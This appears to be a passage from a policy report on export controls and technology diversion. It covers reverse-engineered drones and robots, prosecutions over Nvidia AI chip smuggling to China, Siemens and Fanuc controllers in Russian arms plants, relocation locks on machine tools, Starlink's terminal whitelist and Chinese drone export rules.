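
| | RQ-170 copies | LUCAS | Chinese EUV prototype | Unitree's Go series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Captured aircraft | Damaged Shahed-136 | Former ASML staff and second-hand parts | Published research |
| Time | 2.5 years to a displayed copy | 18 months of development | About six years from the start of recruitment | Two years after the Mini Cheetah |
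| Shape | Copied, partly at a smaller size | Copied | Not copied | Copied, according to researchers |
| Performance | Flight confirmed; stealth, sensors and engine unproven | Used in combat; few published figures | Light but no known chips | A working commercial product |
| Manufacturing | Related models built; numbers unclear | In service at about $35,000 each; capacity unclear | None | Thousands a year |

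In these cases, copying did not proceed in steps from shape to performance to manufacturing. The Chinese lithography team gave up matching the original's size so that its machine would perform at all. Unitree acquired an ability to manufacture that it could not have copied from MIT, because MIT never had it.

The copying times are only roughly comparable, since each is measured between different events, but a better example did not reliably make copying faster. Iran had an almost complete RQ-170 and has not shown that it can match the aircraft, while Unitree apparently worked from documents and outsold every competitor. The copier's existing industry explains the differences better. The United States could already build every part of a Shahed, and China already had suppliers for most of a robot dog. Iran had no comparable industry for stealth aircraft, and no one outside ASML's network, including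 China, could make the mirrors for an EUV machine.

American robot makers have a similar problem with Unitree's robots today. They can buy a Go2 and take it apart, but Kenneally, who moved his motor supply from China to South Korea two years ago, still finds it hard to do without Chinese magnets.

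## AI chips smuggled through shell companies

Nvidia's advanced AI chips are the best-documented recent test of whether an export control can keep a mass-produced product from barred buyers. Anyone could order a Go1, but a Chinese company that wanted the best Nvidia chips usually needed someone to break American law. Court records describe how much some of these people smuggled.

### What the rules forbid

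The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese customers, but BIS, the US export control agency, restricted two of them, the A800 and H800, in October 2023 and a third, the H20, in April 2025. An exporter could apply for a licence, but BIS would normally refuse.

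The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy for some chips on 15 January 2026. Officials decide case by case on licenses for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer as a result, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

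This policy covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports to China from other countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Direct export is therefore the easiest lawful way to get an H200 to China, and also the one American officials can watch most closely.

### A guilty plea in Texas

Three months before the change, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty to smuggling the same chip. According to the Department of Justice's December 2025 announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million to fund the scheme came from China by wire transfer.

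Hsu's company, Hao Global, also pleaded guilty. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney whose office prosecuted them, called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025). Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return, as Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

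The department did not say in its announcement what first drew investigators to Hsu. In a related case, federal officers detained some of the equipment, and prosecutors allege that an executive then discussed false explanations that might get it released. At the time of the announcement, the executive and another man had been arrested but not tried, and the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

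### The server-maker case

A much larger case involves Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia that claimed to be the final user bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers the company bought, although news reports often give it as the value of those diverted.

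The defendants allegedly also deceived Supermicro's compliance staff, who recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the staff saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly tried to pass a Commerce Department inspection in the same way. A visit to the declared address is therefore weak evidence that the servers are there unless the inspector also tests whether they are genuine.

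Surveillance cameras recorded some of the preparations for the inspection, and prosecutors describe the contents of encrypted messages. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large.

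### The allegations against Greg Lui

On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announces charges over more than $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors allege, in claims no court has yet tested, that he used false paperwork and shipped the servers through other countries to get them to China in 2023 and 2024.

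EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based companies between January and October 2024, according to financial records in the indictment, reported by Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, containing some 8,500 chips if each had the usual eight.

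| Case | Period | Value | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Both pleaded guilty |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is at large |
| Lui and EarthMade | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million alleged | Charged |

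### What the intermediaries contributed

Only some of these intermediaries were shell companies. Ganjei said that one shell company, Hao Global, had "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors say that a supposed estate agency exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and never completed a property deal. But EarthMade was a computer dealer, and large server orders are normal in that business. A seller can probably spot an estate agency that wants hundreds of AI chips, whereas a working computer dealer with a hidden customer would look much like any other client.

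In all these cases the intermediary mainly supplied an acceptable name for the paperwork. Owners can register such a company quickly and cheaply, while investigators may need years to establish what it did. American law gives sellers only a modest reason to investigate on their own, because an exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, and a company that asks few questions is less likely to learn something incriminating.

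EconoTimes reports 14 defendants in five American cases, which have produced guilty pleas and judgments but also a ruling that excluded key prosecution evidence.

### How many chips reached China

The best-known estimate of total smuggling is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The paper estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

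To make this estimate, they modelled two smuggling pathways. They broke each into factors, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year, and based the values on public reports. They then weighted the two pathways by probability and combined them. They note that the result is an extrapolation from known cases.

Some of the evidence came from news reports of individual orders, such as one for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. More came from Chinese online marketplaces, where Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for single-chip sellers. If the other sellers had the same average stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips.

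That figure could be too high or too low. Grunewald and Fist note that some listings may be fake and that the biggest sales probably never appear on a public marketplace. Several sellers might also be advertising the same chips, and stock on a given day doesn't measure sales over a year.

Their estimates depend heavily on what reporters happen to uncover. Their October 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there were a concerted effort. In 2025, their median estimate was 11 times as high.

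Later prosecutions make the bottom of the range look too low. If the allegations against Lui are true, his company alone may have moved most of 10,000 chips, largely in 2024. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in a separate case and alleged that 74 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

Dennis adds up four American prosecutions and gets about $974 million, a total that mixes shipments, attempts and payments. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the $120 million order, this would be about 19,500 chips over roughly three years, compared with the median estimate of 140,000 in 2024 alone. Either most smuggling has gone unprosecuted or the median is too high, and these figures don't show which.

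It is also hard to say how much the controls have hurt China. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Reports suggested that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Yet the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Perhaps buyers could easily find a few hundred smuggled chips, but not as many as a leading developer needed.

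### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia used to respond to reports of smuggling by saying that it insisted on its customers and partners following the export rules, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Smuggling could hurt Nvidia, since the government might respond by restricting sales to more countries, but the company still gets paid for chips that are later diverted.

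On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

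The dispute is now mostly about who is responsible. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This does not rule out sales to customers Nvidia could have suspected if it had looked harder. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of putting national security at risk to boost profits.

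Nvidia has trouble tracking where its chips go. It sells most of them to companies that build servers, and those servers may then pass through several distributors. Unitree similarly blamed resellers in 2022, but a server can cost a hundred times as much as a Go1, so Nvidia and its partners can afford to check far more carefully. Nvidia has now created a chief compliance officer position and a board committee on export controls.

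### Nvidia products in Russia

Nvidia's products have reached Russia, another barred destination, as well as China. Russian companies have received over $108 million worth since the invasion of Ukraine, according to customs records that the Finnish broadcaster Yle examined. Most of the products were already under EU or US sanctions when they were exported, according to UNITED24 Media.

More than 300 companies took part in these deliveries, and most made only one. This is a problem for restricted-party lists, because adding a company after its only shipment prevents nothing. The companies were in countries including China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and some goods passed through the EU. Some of the companies may not have been shell companies, or may not have known they were breaking a rule. The head of one Finnish supplier denies violating sanctions.

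The $108 million may be well below the true total. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had supplied Russia with almost 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, in six months. The difference may arise because customs records list a finished server under its manufacturer's name, so a search for Nvidia products would miss the chips inside. The $108 million also doesn't prove that there is a large AI programme, since some of it may have been for ordinary graphics cards, which Nvidia also makes.

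### The majority-ownership rule

One US response was the Affiliates Rule, a September 2025 rule on firms at least half owned by companies on US restricted-party lists. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the listed owners' shares are added together, so the rule would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

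The rule has hardly been in force because BIS suspended it during trade talks with China, and it remains suspended. China has also paused some of its own controls. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a further two-month suspension from 10 November 2026, which the Chinese commerce ministry linked to the same talks. Both governments are evidently using these controls as leverage, and exporters have to prepare for a rule that may never take effect.

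The rule would probably have made little difference to the American prosecutions. Advanced chips already needed a licence for China regardless of who bought them. Hsu and Lui also owned their companies themselves, so an ownership check would have found a private individual and no listed parent. The rule would matter more for ordinary goods, including many robot parts, which need a licence only if the buyer is listed.

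It also leaves out companies whose Chinese owners are not on a list. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into US-based, Chinese-owned companies that had obtained Nvidia's chips. Some later leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. The first sale in such a chain is domestic, so it normally needs no export licence.

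Under a November 2026 rule, BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule would have affected Lui's alleged shipments, because the destinations he declared did not require a licence at the time. Officials will now see the supposed buyer's name before the goods leave, though they will also have many more applications to examine.

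### Who enforces the rules

In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected diversion took place. BIS spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on evading the chip controls. Chinese law and an agreement with China also limit what American officers can investigate there.

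BIS received an extra $44 million for 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers. It has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. These amounts look small next to the sums at stake, but new officers will need time to learn the work, and more staff in Singapore still could not inspect a data centre in China.

Penalties have become large enough to worry established companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports, more than BIS's entire budget of $191 million the year before. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures after selling to an alias of a Chinese military university. BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. Such cases give sellers a reason to ask more questions,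 but a shell company with no assets has much less to fear from a fine.

### Chips that report their location

Grunewald and Fist also propose location verification, which would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. BIS could require regular proof as a condition of an export licence. Unlike the location locks on some factory machines, location verification would not have to disable the chip.

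One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

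A smuggler could leave the chip offline, but BIS would then know from the missing reports which chip to ask about and who had bought it. That would be a big improvement on counting boxes in a warehouse. The scheme would still be vulnerable to key extraction like that shown in the 2025 attacks on server chips, and it would not detect Chinese customers who rent chips that are actually in Malaysia.

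Nvidia has deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Huang says helps detect and prevent smuggling. His statement does not include a success rate. He also told the committee that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### Foreign parts in Unitree's robots

Chinese robot makers buy American chips as well. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and supply-chain risks, examined the prospectus Unitree published in 2026 for its Shanghai stock-market listing. Imported materials made up about 20% of Unitree's purchases, and it bought some of them through intermediaries in China.

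Kharon inferred the foreign brands from the suppliers, because the prospectus does not name them. One supplier sells Unitree "certain international-brand" computing modules, and the only such brand in its online listings is Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots. Another supplies cameras and has distributed Intel's RealSense depth cameras. A third sells chips from American and European companies, including the switches that control power to a robot's motors. The Jetson identification is fairly secure, because Nvidia had announced that Unitree was an early adopter of a new Jetson model.

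These intermediaries are ordinary distributors, and Kharon's findings do not suggest that the purchases were illegal. But the distributors would make a future restriction harder to enforce. If the United States put Unitree on a restricted-party list, an American supplier could stop selling to Unitree and still sell to a Chinese distributor with hundreds of customers. The majority-ownership rule would not help, because Unitree does not have to own its distributors.

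Sunny Cheung, who testified to Congress about robot parts, thinks the 20% figure understates Unitree's dependence, because Chinese-made parts may rely on foreign machines and components. Unitree says in its prospectus that export controls could affect its supplies. But the G1's main board has a Chinese Rockchip processor, so losing Nvidia's modules might hurt Unitree's more advanced AI functions without stopping its robots from walking.

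### Thousands of chips or one robot

Unitree has to keep buying parts, much as a Chinese AI developer has to keep buying chips. A control that makes supplies slow, expensive or unreliable can therefore harm them even if some shipments get through. BIS's rules reflect this. Its November 2026 restriction on remote access applies only to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, so BIS was evidently willing to allow smaller amounts. The threshold equals about 760 H200 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each.

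No such threshold would work against someone who wants to study a robot, because one or two units may be enough. Large orders are also easier to detect. Investigators in the chip cases could follow payments of $50 million and $176 million, and the alleged server scheme needed a warehouse. A single Go2 fits in a car and would not stand out among thousands of ordinary sales.

Chip buyers can rent computing power in another country without obtaining the chips, but a laboratory that wants to open up a robot has to obtain the robot itself. For most current models, it can simply order one.

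## Machine tools in Russian factories and machines that can be disabled remotely

A machine tool shapes metal by cutting, drilling or grinding it. In a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a controller reads a program describing the finished part, drives the motors that move the cutter, checks the position with sensors and corrects any error. The most capable machines, called five-axis machines, move along three straight axes and rotate about two more, so they can often reach every side of a curved part in one operation. On a simpler machine, a worker has to unclamp and reposition the part, which adds a small error each time.

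Arms makers need these machines for the same reason as carmakers. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) notes in *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025) that a machine tool can be used to make cars or centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling*, Russia can't produce missiles or air-defence systems without CNC machines, and it imported nearly all its CNC machines before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

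Machine tools raise many of the same export control problems as industrial robots. Both combine motors, sensors and a controller, have mostly civilian buyers, and last long enough to change owners several times. The Japanese company Fanuc makes both robots and controllers for machine tools. But an arms factory has to keep its machine tools running for years, so their manufacturer can still hinder it after the sale by withholding support. This would matter less to a laboratory that buys a robot to take it apart, since it may need the robot for only a few weeks.

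### Siemens and Fanuc controllers in Russia

Only a handful of companies, including Siemens of Germany and Fanuc, make the best controllers. Thousands of Chinese firms buy these controllers and build machines around them. The sale is legal if the buyer is a civilian manufacturer. The finished machine then counts as Chinese, and China has not joined the sanctions against Russia.

In June 2026 StateWatch, the Kyiv research centre that also studied Russia's ground robots, described how machine tools reach Russian arms plants. It focused on Promoil, a Russian distributor whose commercial proposals list the arms makers Kalashnikov and Uralvagonzavod as partners. The United States imposed sanctions on Promoil in 2023, and the company's net income rose sixfold that year to 2 billion roubles (about $28 million).

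Promoil's February 2025 catalogue listed many machines under two brands almost unknown outside Russia. Nearly all the machines had Siemens or Fanuc controllers. StateWatch traced the brands to NEWAY and TAIKAN in China and AKIRA SEIKI in Taiwan by comparing the machines in customers' promotional videos with other firms' products.

The catalogue shows what Promoil offered but not what it delivered. The videos are better evidence of delivery because one shows the machines inside a Russian factory that advertises its work for the aviation and rocket industries. Neither the catalogue nor the videos show when Siemens or Fanuc sold the controllers, or what the companies knew about the final buyers.

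Siemens replied that it had supplied no sanctioned goods to Russia and had no direct commercial relationship with TAIKAN, which does not rule out TAIKAN buying its controllers from a distributor. It also conceded that some goods might reach Russia without its knowledge. Fanuc said that it makes customers promise in writing not to supply its controllers to Russia, and that it would drop partners who break the promise. It declined to discuss NEWAY or AKIRA SEIKI, citing confidentiality. The three machine builders did not answer.

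StateWatch concludes that only the controller makers have the leverage to stop this trade, though the Chinese government could stop it too, and Western governments could sanction the machine builders. Siemens and Fanuc still have more information to act on than Unitree did after the arms fair in 2022. They now know the names of the builders and the models, while Unitree had only a video of a covered robot.

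### What sanctions did to one supplier

A delivery list from the Russian subsidiary of Priminer, a Chinese-German machine builder, gives some idea of how much a sanction achieves. Moiseienko examined it in *German Engineering for Russia's Army*, an investigation for UNITED24 Media. The list records more than 100 transactions between August 2021 and June 2024, all for machines with Siemens or Fanuc controllers. The recipients include two makers of military drones and a maker of fuses for shells. Some of the listed shipments were still only planned, but customs records for 2023 and 2024 confirm repeated deliveries of the same models.

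The United States sanctioned the subsidiary in February 2024. Shipments from Priminer's Chinese factory then fell significantly, according to customs data, but continued to other Russian importers until at least December. Moiseienko also obtained letters about an order of 17 machines for a Russian artillery institute. In the first, from October 2024, the dealer said that the manufacturer had refused to supply them because of the sanctions. By January 2025 the dealer reported that it had delivered everything, under a different product name. Priminer gave no substantive comment.

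The sanction reduced the flow of machines and delayed at least one order. It probably also made the machines more expensive, though the documents don't show by how much. But it came two years into the full-scale war, after most of the deliveries on the list.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that Chinese shipments of CNC machine tools to Russia had risen about tenfold, from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023, according to Russian customs filings. These totals include machines for ordinary factories and do not show who made the machines' controllers.

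### Machines that stop when someone moves them

Some Japanese builders try to keep control of a machine after the sale by fitting it with a relocation detector, a form of location lock. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association explains in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) that the machine stops working if the detector senses that it has been moved, or shaken harder than a set limit.

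Once a machine has been disabled, its owner can't restart it without the maker. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes how the company, one of the largest builders, fits GPS-based devices to all its machines. Before the company activates a machine, an employee responsible for export control registers the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the colleague who will go there. The colleague takes a GPS reading on arrival and checks that it matches the registered coordinates. If someone later moves the machine without permission, it stays off.

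Yamazaki Mazak, another Japanese builder, adopted a simpler procedure years earlier. After someone moves a machine, its owner has to get a new code from the company, American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* reports. The magazine's commentator welcomed this because builders previously had no control over the resale market. The president of the company's American business admitted that the relocation detectors might put off some customers, according to the magazine's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.

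A detector can only establish where a machine is, so it does not react if an approved customer starts making missile parts at the registered address. DMG MORI tries to prevent this by investigating buyers through documents and visits before the sale, and has extended these checks to sales of the machines it builds in the United States, Europe, China and India.

### Evidence on whether the detectors work

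No builder appears to have published how many diverted machines its detectors have stopped, or how often the detectors have failed. This is unsurprising, since a company that announced a success would also reveal that its machine had reached the wrong people.

The Russian cases are hardly a test of relocation detectors, because they concern Chinese and Taiwanese machines in which only the controller came from Siemens or Fanuc. A detector on a complete Japanese machine has no effect on a Japanese controller that a Chinese firm has bought separately. The controller would need its own lock, and StateWatch does not report either company mentioning one. StateWatch also reproduces a photograph of rows of Japanese Okuma machines at a Kalashnikov plant, but it dates from 2017, and there is no indication of whether those machines had detectors.

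The best evidence in the detectors' favour is indirect. In 2025 METI made machine tools with relocation detectors eligible, when exported to certain countries, for a type of bulk licence, which lets an approved exporter ship repeatedly without applying each time. METI evidently thinks the detectors reduce the risk enough to justify less paperwork, though its explanation of the change includes no success rate.

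The Chinese commentator Liu Ge says that Japanese makers remotely locked machines after factories in China had merely moved them or changed a setting, and then charged high fees to unlock them. A commentary on the Taiwanese site yam News (2026) repeats this without naming a factory, a maker or a date. It is believable that machines stopped after being moved, because the detectors are designed to stop them. The high fees would be more serious, but nobody has documented them.

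### What Japan changed in August 2026

Chinese reports in August 2026 described a much stricter Japanese export rule for machine tools. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) reported that from 16 August exporters would need a separate licence for every high-end five-axis machine and for many parts and services. Approval would take 45 to 180 days instead of about 15. People's Daily Online (2026), a Chinese state outlet, added that Japan might refuse more than 80% of applications from sectors such as aerospace and semiconductors.

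The amendment that METI promulgated for that date instead adds eight technologies to a list of know-how that companies must report to METI before they sign certain contracts to transfer it abroad. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items*, went through the ministry's official table of changes, and five-axis machine tools are not among the eight. The obligation covers only knowledge of how to design or manufacture the listed items, so it does not apply to exports of finished machines.

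People's Daily Online correctly describes the same amendment as an extension of the reporting system, but then says it means individual licences for machine tools, which doesn't follow. Hamamoto wrote before the amendment took effect, so there could be another rule of the same date that his column doesn't cover. But the Shenzhen bulletin cites a Chinese legal publication for its account, not METI, and mentions new Japanese controls on chip-making equipment from about two weeks earlier. The Japanese equipment maker DISCO (2026) looked for an official announcement of controls said to have begun on 1 August and found none. The machine-tool rule that the Chinese reports describe probably does not exist.

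The real amendment is much milder. METI says it wants companies to manage their technology properly, not to stop transferring it. After receiving a report, the ministry discusses the risks with the company and normally decides within 30 days whether to demand a licence application. According to Hamamoto, the maximum penalty for failing to report is six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, whereas transferring controlled technology without a licence can bring seven years in prison and a fine of 20 million yen.

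One of the eight additions could matter to robot makers because it covers know-how for permanent magnets, which robots' motors contain. Japanese companies now have to report plans to transfer this know-how to a factory in any country outside a group of 27 that Japan trusts.

Japan's export list already covers certain machine tools with electronic control of two or more axes, according to the English version on Japanese Law Translation, a government website. In 2025, the industry ministry, METI, also tightened the procedure for used machines. Machines lose precision with age, so a reseller may measure an old one and conclude that it is no longer accurate enough to need a licence. If the machine is less than 20 years old, the reseller now has to check such measurements with the manufacturer and notify METI.

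### The farm machinery from Melitopol

The best-known case of a maker or dealer disabling stolen machines involves tractors and harvesters. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian forces occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer there. The dealership used GPS to track some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

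CNN's account came from an unnamed local contact, who thought the thieves could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. The lock seems to have worked, at least for a while, but it could not return the harvesters to the dealer or stop the thieves from taking them apart.

The writer Cory Doctorow warned that month that if someone can disable a stolen harvester in Chechnya, the same can happen to any farmer's tractor. The maker could do this, and so could a government that pressured the maker or an intruder who broke into the maker's systems.

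### Starlink's list of approved terminals

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Ukrainian forces depend on it, but Russian troops had also obtained terminals and mounted some on drones. SpaceX could not tell the two sides apart by location alone, because both were using terminals along the same front. Cutting off the whole area would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

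In early February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government therefore limited service in Ukraine to terminals that their owners had registered on an approved list. Within days the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the Russian terminals had stopped working, and Russian military bloggers complained of lost connections. Some Ukrainian users who had not registered in time also lost service.

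SpaceX previously needed a reason to block a terminal, and it might not have had one if the terminal had changed hands several times. With an approved list, the owner has to justify keeping the terminal connected. The register is now the weak point, because a terminal in the wrong hands will still work if someone acceptable has registered it.

SpaceX also has an advantage over a machine-tool builder because its terminals are useless without satellites that SpaceX controls, much as a company controls an AI model on its own server. A machine tool can cut metal without any outside service, so its lock has to be inside the machine, where the owner has physical access to it.

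### The costs and benefits of location locks

Location locks are most useful against a buyer who wants to use many machines for a long time. Even if a skilled team could get one locked machine working again, an arms plant with 17 machines needs all of them to run reliably and stay accurate. The maker can also refuse repairs and spare parts. So even a lock that occasionally fails may make diversion a poor investment.

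The lock does little to stop someone from learning how a machine is built, because they can take it apart without starting the motors. A lock may make it harder to study how the machine behaves in use, but it won't hinder anyone who studies or tampers with the machine at its approved address.

Relocation detectors mostly affect honest owners. Suppose that each year owners lawfully move 300 of a builder's machines and another ten are diverted (both figures are invented). Even if the detectors catch every diversion, about 97% of the machines they stop will belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Those owners can avoid a stoppage by calling the builder before a move, as JMTBA asks them to, but the moves it lists include those caused by bankruptcy or evacuation from a disaster, when calling ahead may be difficult. The association tells owners who can't reach the supplier to consult the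 manufacturer, but doesn't say what to do if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

If a maker can lock its machines remotely, an intruder in its systems might be able to stop thousands of them in different countries at once, which is the danger Doctorow described. Fear of such a takeover is also behind import bans on foreign robots. The detectors on machine tools carry less of this risk if they work entirely inside the machine, with no standing connection to the maker. An ordinary fault can do similar damage where customers depend on the maker's service. In July 2025 a software failure cut off Starlink users around the world, including Ukrainian units at the front, for about two and a half hours.

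Locks may also persuade customers to buy elsewhere. China overtook Germany as the world's largest exporter of machine tools, with 21.6% of world exports against Germany's 16.7%, according to German industry figures quoted by People's Daily Online. Japanese builders earn about a third of their export income in China, so they have good reason not to annoy customers there. Buyers of the most advanced machines have less choice. Chinese firms make most of the country's five-axis machines, but only 30% to 39% of the advanced controllers, according to the yam News commentary. Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the Chinese manufacturer Gree, admits that her company's machines can't yet fully replace the best Japanese ones, although Gree has spent over 6 billion yuan on developing them.

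Legged robots would be harder to lock to a location than machine tools. A milling machine weighs several tonnes and should stay where the installers put it, so any large movement is suspicious. A robot dog walks, falls over and travels in the back of a van. Its maker would have to approve an area rather than a single spot, and the robot would have to work out its position indoors, where GPS is often unreliable. A narrow area would cause constant trouble for firms that rent out robots for shows, while an area as large as a country would not stop a laboratory inside it from using the robot.

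## Export controls on drones

Small drones travel even more than robot dogs, and they are too cheap for their makers to visit every buyer, so governments have mostly tried to control their sale. Drones became the first mass-market robots that several states put under export controls. AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) reports that one Chinese company, DJI, has held more than two-thirds of the world market in recent years. Chinese controls therefore apply to most of the world's supply, and American controls to a small part of it.

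### China's first controls, in 2023 and 2024

China had restricted exports of a few high-performance drones for years, but it extended its controls much further on 1 September 2023. By then, the war in Ukraine had made drones a standard weapon. The commerce ministry began to require export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars, targeting lasers, radio equipment and anti-drone systems. It also placed some consumer drones under export control for up to two years and banned the export of all other civilian drones for military use.

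The rules did not name any country. By then, the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both flying DJI drones in large numbers, although DJI had suspended its business in both countries in April 2022.

A year later the ministry lifted the temporary control on consumer drones and revised the list of parts to include precise motion sensors, but kept the prohibition on military use. That prohibition depends on what the exporter knows about the final buyer, so it has much the same weakness as Unitree's statement that its robots are for civilians.

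### What reached Russia and Ukraine

Trade data show a large gap between the value of Chinese drone shipments to Russia and to Ukraine that began before the controls. In September 2023 The New York Times reported that Chinese companies had shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drones to Russia in the first half of the year, and about $200,000 worth directly to Ukraine. Ukraine got millions of dollars' worth of Chinese drones and parts in other ways, mostly through European intermediaries. Ukrainian drone makers also told the newspaper that Chinese suppliers were cutting back sales to them.

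Intermediaries make trade data hard to interpret. If a Polish distributor takes over orders that a Ukrainian company used to place in Shenzhen, Chinese exports to Ukraine fall and exports to Poland rise, even though the same drones reach the front.

Ukraine's supply of Chinese drones and parts seems to have become less reliable after 2023. Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that Chinese manufacturers had begun limiting sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers to the United States and Europe, where many of the parts for Ukraine's drones were bought. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine and other European countries but still sold them to Russia. China denied taking sides.

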